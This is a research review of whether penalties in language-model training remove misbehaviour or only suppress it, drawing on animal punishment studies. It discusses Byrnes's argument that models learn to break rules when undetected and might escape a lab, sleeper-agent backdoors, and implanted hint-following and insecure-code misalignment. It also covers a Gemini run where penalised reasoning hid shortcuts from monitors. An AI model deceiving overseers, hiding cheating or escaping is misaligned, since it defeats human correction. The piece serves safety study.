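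These results count against the general claim that punishment teaches a model nothing useful. But in mathematics a program can check every final answer, so a wrong answer is almost always penalised. Penalties are riskier in tasks where the grader mistakes some bad responses for good ones.

### Learning not to get caught

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases an argument about future AI on this risk. In a 2025 essay he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible behaviour or the state of the outside world. Nearly all rewards in AI training fit this definition. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. No overseer catches every violation, so breaking the rules sometimes scores better than following them, and the motive that scores consistently well is "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them".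 Byrnes expects training to produce this motive, and expects it to generalise until the system would copy itself out of the laboratory if it were sure that no one would notice.

The worked example supports part of this. An unnoticed shortcut can become more frequent even when it earns no more reward than honesty, and it does so faster if it earns more. With rewards of (−1, 1, 0), the logit changes are −0.40, +0.36 and +0.04. But the example contains no motives. To conclude that a system would want to escape, Byrnes must also assume that it plans ahead and has learned to value undetected rule-breaking in general. He is mainly writing about future systems that learn as brains do. He thinks the argument also applies to language models if their abilities come to depend mostly on training by rewards, which he did not believe was true of the models of the time.

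A developer could respond by staging tempting opportunities to misbehave and penalising the model whenever it takes one. If the model can't tell these traps from real opportunities, it might learn to dislike sneaky behaviour altogether. Byrnes argues that it would instead get better at recognising traps. He compares the model to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot left the guards dead and the door open, with a bus waiting outside, we would expect the prisoner to leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him want to escape any less.

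The reply shows that punishment can leave a motive intact, as it did in the hungry rats. But the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him. A model's motives, if it has any, come partly from the same training as the penalty, and the penalty changes the weights that produce them. If the same weights produce both caught and uncaught cheating, penalising the caught cheating could also reduce the uncaught. Byrnes may be right that it won't, but that depends on how penalties generalise in models, which the prisoner example can't show.

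Another objection was that overseers need only be good enough that the model cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes answered that this concerns whether a system will get the chance to misbehave, while his claim is about what it would do if it had that chance. A developer who can keep a model under supervision may care more about the first question, but the second becomes urgent once supervision lapses.

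### Differences in mechanism

The formula does not depend on fear or pain. In Skinner's theory, the alternative to a punished response grows stronger because it brings relief from a threat, whereas in the formula the alternatives become more likely because they scored above the average. A change of this kind is therefore not evidence that the model dreads the penalty, and a model that shifts to an unnoticed shortcut need not be trying to avoid anything.

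A score also can't work as a signal the way Azrin and Holz proposed, because it normally doesn't appear in the text the model reads. The model can still learn cues that go with penalties. If developers penalise cheating only in prompts that look like tests, training may reduce cheating mainly in such prompts.

Skinner and Estes both explained the recovery of punished behaviour by what the rat learns after the punishment ends. A model keeps its changed weights when developers stop training it, and even further training does not necessarily bring the behaviour back. If every response earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the expected change to the weights is zero. The behaviour returns only if later training favours it, if training on something else restores it by accident through shared weights, or if users give the model prompts on which the penalties did not change its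 behaviour.

The formula cannot distinguish suppression from removal, because it describes only how often each response occurs.

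## What happens when misbehaviour is trained out of language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported that adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, could hide an implanted behaviour without removing it. This resembles renewal, the return of punished behaviour in another setting, more closely than it resembles avoidance, because the finding doesn't require a model to seek relief from a penalty. A model could similarly learn to behave well on prompts like those in its corrective training and keep its old behaviour elsewhere.

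The researchers had also implanted the behaviour on purpose. Their finding shows that corrective training can fail in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because a designed behaviour may be harder to train out than one that arises by accident.

### Two models that misbehave

He and colleagues also implanted misbehaviour, but they compared several ways of training it out and measured how long the effect of each lasted. They mainly used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and made two misbehaving versions of it.

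The researchers created the hint-following version using 2,000 multiple-choice questions with worked answers, and planted a hint in 80% of them. Some hints were claims by supposed experts, and others imitated grading code, data labels or system notes. Partway through each answer to a question with a hint, the researchers inserted text that points out the hint, states an intention to follow it and then reads like a normal attempt to solve the problem. The resulting model followed hints 70.3% of the time.

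The insecure-code version misbehaves without a hint. The researchers fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding requests answered with code containing subtle security flaws. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier found that such training also makes models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. When a user mentioned being bored, for example, this model suggested expired medications. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Of these answers, 29.5% scored below 30.

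Two of the treatments were supervised fine-tuning on good answers and a form of scored training called GRPO. Once the model stops producing bad answers, GRPO has little left to penalise. He and colleagues designed a method called PEARL to get around this. They saved bad answers from the misbehaving model, cut each one off at a random point and made the model under treatment continue from there. The training program scored only the continuation. This kept training the model to recover from answers that had already started to go wrong.

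The treatments for the hint-following model used questions with hints. The insecure-code model had no hint to target, so the researchers used 500 general requests for advice, with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, the GRPO and PEARL treatments for this model began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The last column gives figures for an untreated copy of GPT-OSS-20B that had not been trained to misbehave.

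| Misbehaviour and stage | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following hints, after treatment | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% | 26.1% |
| After 6,000 unrelated examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% | Not reported |
| After 2,000 examples of the bad behaviour | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% | Not reported |
| Harmful answers, after treatment | 3.83% | 3.15% | 1.02% | 1.45% |
| After 18,000 insecure-code examples | 14.82% | 6.28% | 1.67% | 26.52% |

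### Ending the treatment

The unrelated examples, which correspond to switching off the shock, were mathematics and coding problems with worked solutions. Hint-following roughly doubled after this training, so some of it came back without anyone teaching it again. But it stayed far below 70.3%, and below the original model's 26.1%.

The new training may have undone part of the correction, letting the model drift back towards its original tendency to follow hints. The insecure-code model fits this explanation. The original GPT-OSS-20B rarely gives harmful answers, and unrelated training hardly revived them in the treated models. In the runs used for this test, the rate of harmful answers fell from 3.62% to 0.88% after supervised fine-tuning and stayed below 1% after GRPO and PEARL.

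The results for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fit less well. After GRPO alone, the model still cheated, following hints at a rate of 74.8%. He and colleagues think its answers varied too little for it to learn anything useful from the scores. Unrelated training then cut the rate to 5.2%, well below the original model's 19.8%. Practice at reasoning may therefore discourage hint-following by itself. The researchers do not report giving the original model the same practice, which they would have needed to do to separate the two effects.

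### Teaching the misbehaviour again

Retraining on the bad examples is more like once again giving the rat food for pressing. After 2,000 such examples, the models treated with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO followed more than a third of the hints. But the researchers report no figure for the original model after training on the same examples, so the hint experiment can't show whether any of the original learning survived.

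He and colleagues report the comparison for insecure code in an appendix. They trained the original model on 18,000 examples (three passes through the same 6,000), and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.45% to 26.52%. All three treated models ended below 26.52%, so by this measure none of them relearned the behaviour faster than a model that had never had it.

However, the treated models had also trained on 500 examples of safe advice, which gave them an advantage. If that training makes a model resist insecure code, it could hide learning left over from the first time, as slow relearning hid it in the punished rats.

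Another treatment in the same appendix helps with this problem. The researchers fine-tuned the insecure-code model to recognise which news summaries it had written itself, a task that contains no advice about safety. The model's rate of harmful answers fell to 5.23%. When they retrained it on insecure code, the rate reached 14.12% after 2,000 examples and 25.68% after 18,000. These rates are close to the original model's 13.31% and 26.52%, so the earlier misbehaviour does not seem to have made the treated model relearn it faster. This is the best evidence in the experiment that training can remove a behaviour, at least as measured by the eight test questions.

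### Is the penalty to blame?

In the insecure-code model, supervised fine-tuning, which uses no penalties, was less durable than GRPO. Retraining brought harmful answers back to 14.82% after supervised fine-tuning alone, but only to 6.28% when GRPO had followed it. After GRPO alone, retraining raised the rate from 0.25% to 3.22%. If penalties merely suppressed misbehaviour while imitation removed it, supervised fine-tuning should have lasted longer.

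This counts against blaming punishment itself for the return of misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that penalties made GRPO's effects last. GRPO also rewards good answers, and it trains the model on its own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses answers from elsewhere. GRPO also didn't always do better. On hints, the two methods were about equally durable in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning worked where GRPO alone failed, and it even held up better than PEARL after 2,000 bad examples.

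The range of situations covered in training seems to matter more. PEARL differs from GRPO mainly in making the model continue from bad beginnings. It also uses up to three times as many sampled answers, so He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number in a further test on insecure code. After 18,000 retraining examples, 1.50% of answers were harmful with GRPO and 0.12% with PEARL. The extra samples had improved GRPO's results, but training on bad beginnings still made a difference.

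### Prompts that resemble the old training

A model that behaves well on standard questions may still misbehave on other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled a coding task, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

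In a related experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of example from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when they added the coding instructions. A cue unrelated to code also worked. After training on a mixture of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

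This is the closest parallel in language models to renewal. But these models had received no penalties during the correction, and renewal in rats also occurs after extinction, so the return isn't specific to punishment in either case. Scored training doesn't reliably prevent it either. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found the same pattern after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

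Dubiński and colleagues did find that corrective training of this kind often lowered the rate of harmful answers, even when the cue was present. But their results weaken the case that He and colleagues removed the behaviour. That team tested its models on the original eight questions and 48 others, but reports no test with prompts resembling the insecure-code training. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary questions may give them much more often when someone asks for Python.

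### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. He and colleagues scored only the final answers to the hinted questions, then checked whether the models still cheated in their reasoning. In the untreated hint-following model, 33% of the responses that ended with the right answer had reasoning that was leading towards the planted one. After every treatment, the figure was 7% or less. The check covered only 30 questions, but there was no sign in it that the cheating had moved into the reasoning.

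*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions became 26% more common during the run, so the model had not stopped cheating. The 61% refers to how often words associated with cheating appeared, not to the number of shortcuts. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts it took.

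Google compared this small run, which was neither planned as an experiment nor part of any production model, with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in the second run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the first, although the runs may have differed in other ways. A single comparison can't show how large the effect usually is. It is also weak evidence that the penalty made shortcuts more common, because shortcuts can spread in any training where they score well.

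The result resembles the case of the dog that stops growling but may still bite. It also fits the penalty formula, since taking the shortcut without mentioning it is an alternative that the penalty on reasoning misses. It does not show what happens when developers penalise the shortcuts themselves and catch them reliably. Dragan and Popa present the result as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

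### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look in a model's weights for what produces a behaviour, without waiting for the behaviour to return. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for abusive language in GPT-2, a small early model. They first identified groups of weights that make abusive words more likely when the text activates them. They then trained the model on pairs of continuations, making the polite one more probable and the abusive one less so. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

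The groups of weights behind the abuse had hardly changed. Small adjustments across the rest of the model had altered its internal activity so that the text activated these groups less. When the researchers strengthened the triggers of just seven of the groups tenfold, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They concluded that the training had bypassed the ability to produce abuse rather than removed it. However, this drastic intervention shows only that the weights could still produce abuse, not that ordinary use or further training would bring it back.

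Part of their explanation of how the model avoids abuse did not hold up. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took several models and set only the abusive components to their post-training activity levels. This accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, so most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere. These results do not contradict the finding that the abusive components survive training.

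Other researchers have described safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place (reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). If the wrapper were a filter on the model's output, safety training should mainly change the last stages of the model's calculations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared recognisable features of a model's internal activity before and after training on several tasks. Safety training was the only task that mostly disrupted features in the earlier stages. This makes a simple output filter less likely, but the abilities may still remain, because a feature can change without disappearing.

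A change deep inside the model could also explain why general advice corrected the insecure-code model. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) found that training on insecure code disturbs a shared pattern of internal activity that governs aligned behaviour across many subjects. Training that restored this pattern could improve answers even on subjects it did not cover. However, the models that misbehaved only when prompts resembled code suggest that such a repair can depend on the setting.

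There is also evidence that training can change an internal state along with the behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) measured patterns in a model's activity that the researchers associate with frustration and desperation. Both rose when the model's work was rejected. The researchers then fine-tuned several versions and measured them all on the same conversations, written by the original model, so that any drop in the readings could not be due to a fine-tuned version writing more calmly. Every version had lower readings and misbehaved less, in one case by 16.3 percentage points.

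A model may misbehave less after training even if the cause of the misbehaviour remains. The fine-tuned versions also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement had little to do with rejection. Only two kinds of training reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection provokes, and both made the model worse at correcting its errors.

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability from forming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models with 6.9 billion weights that were made safe during their initial training on text. These models still resisted harmful retraining after 10,000 steps on material about biological threats. That is a far heavier test than the 2,000 examples that revived hint-following, although removing knowledge of biology is different from removing a habit of following hints.
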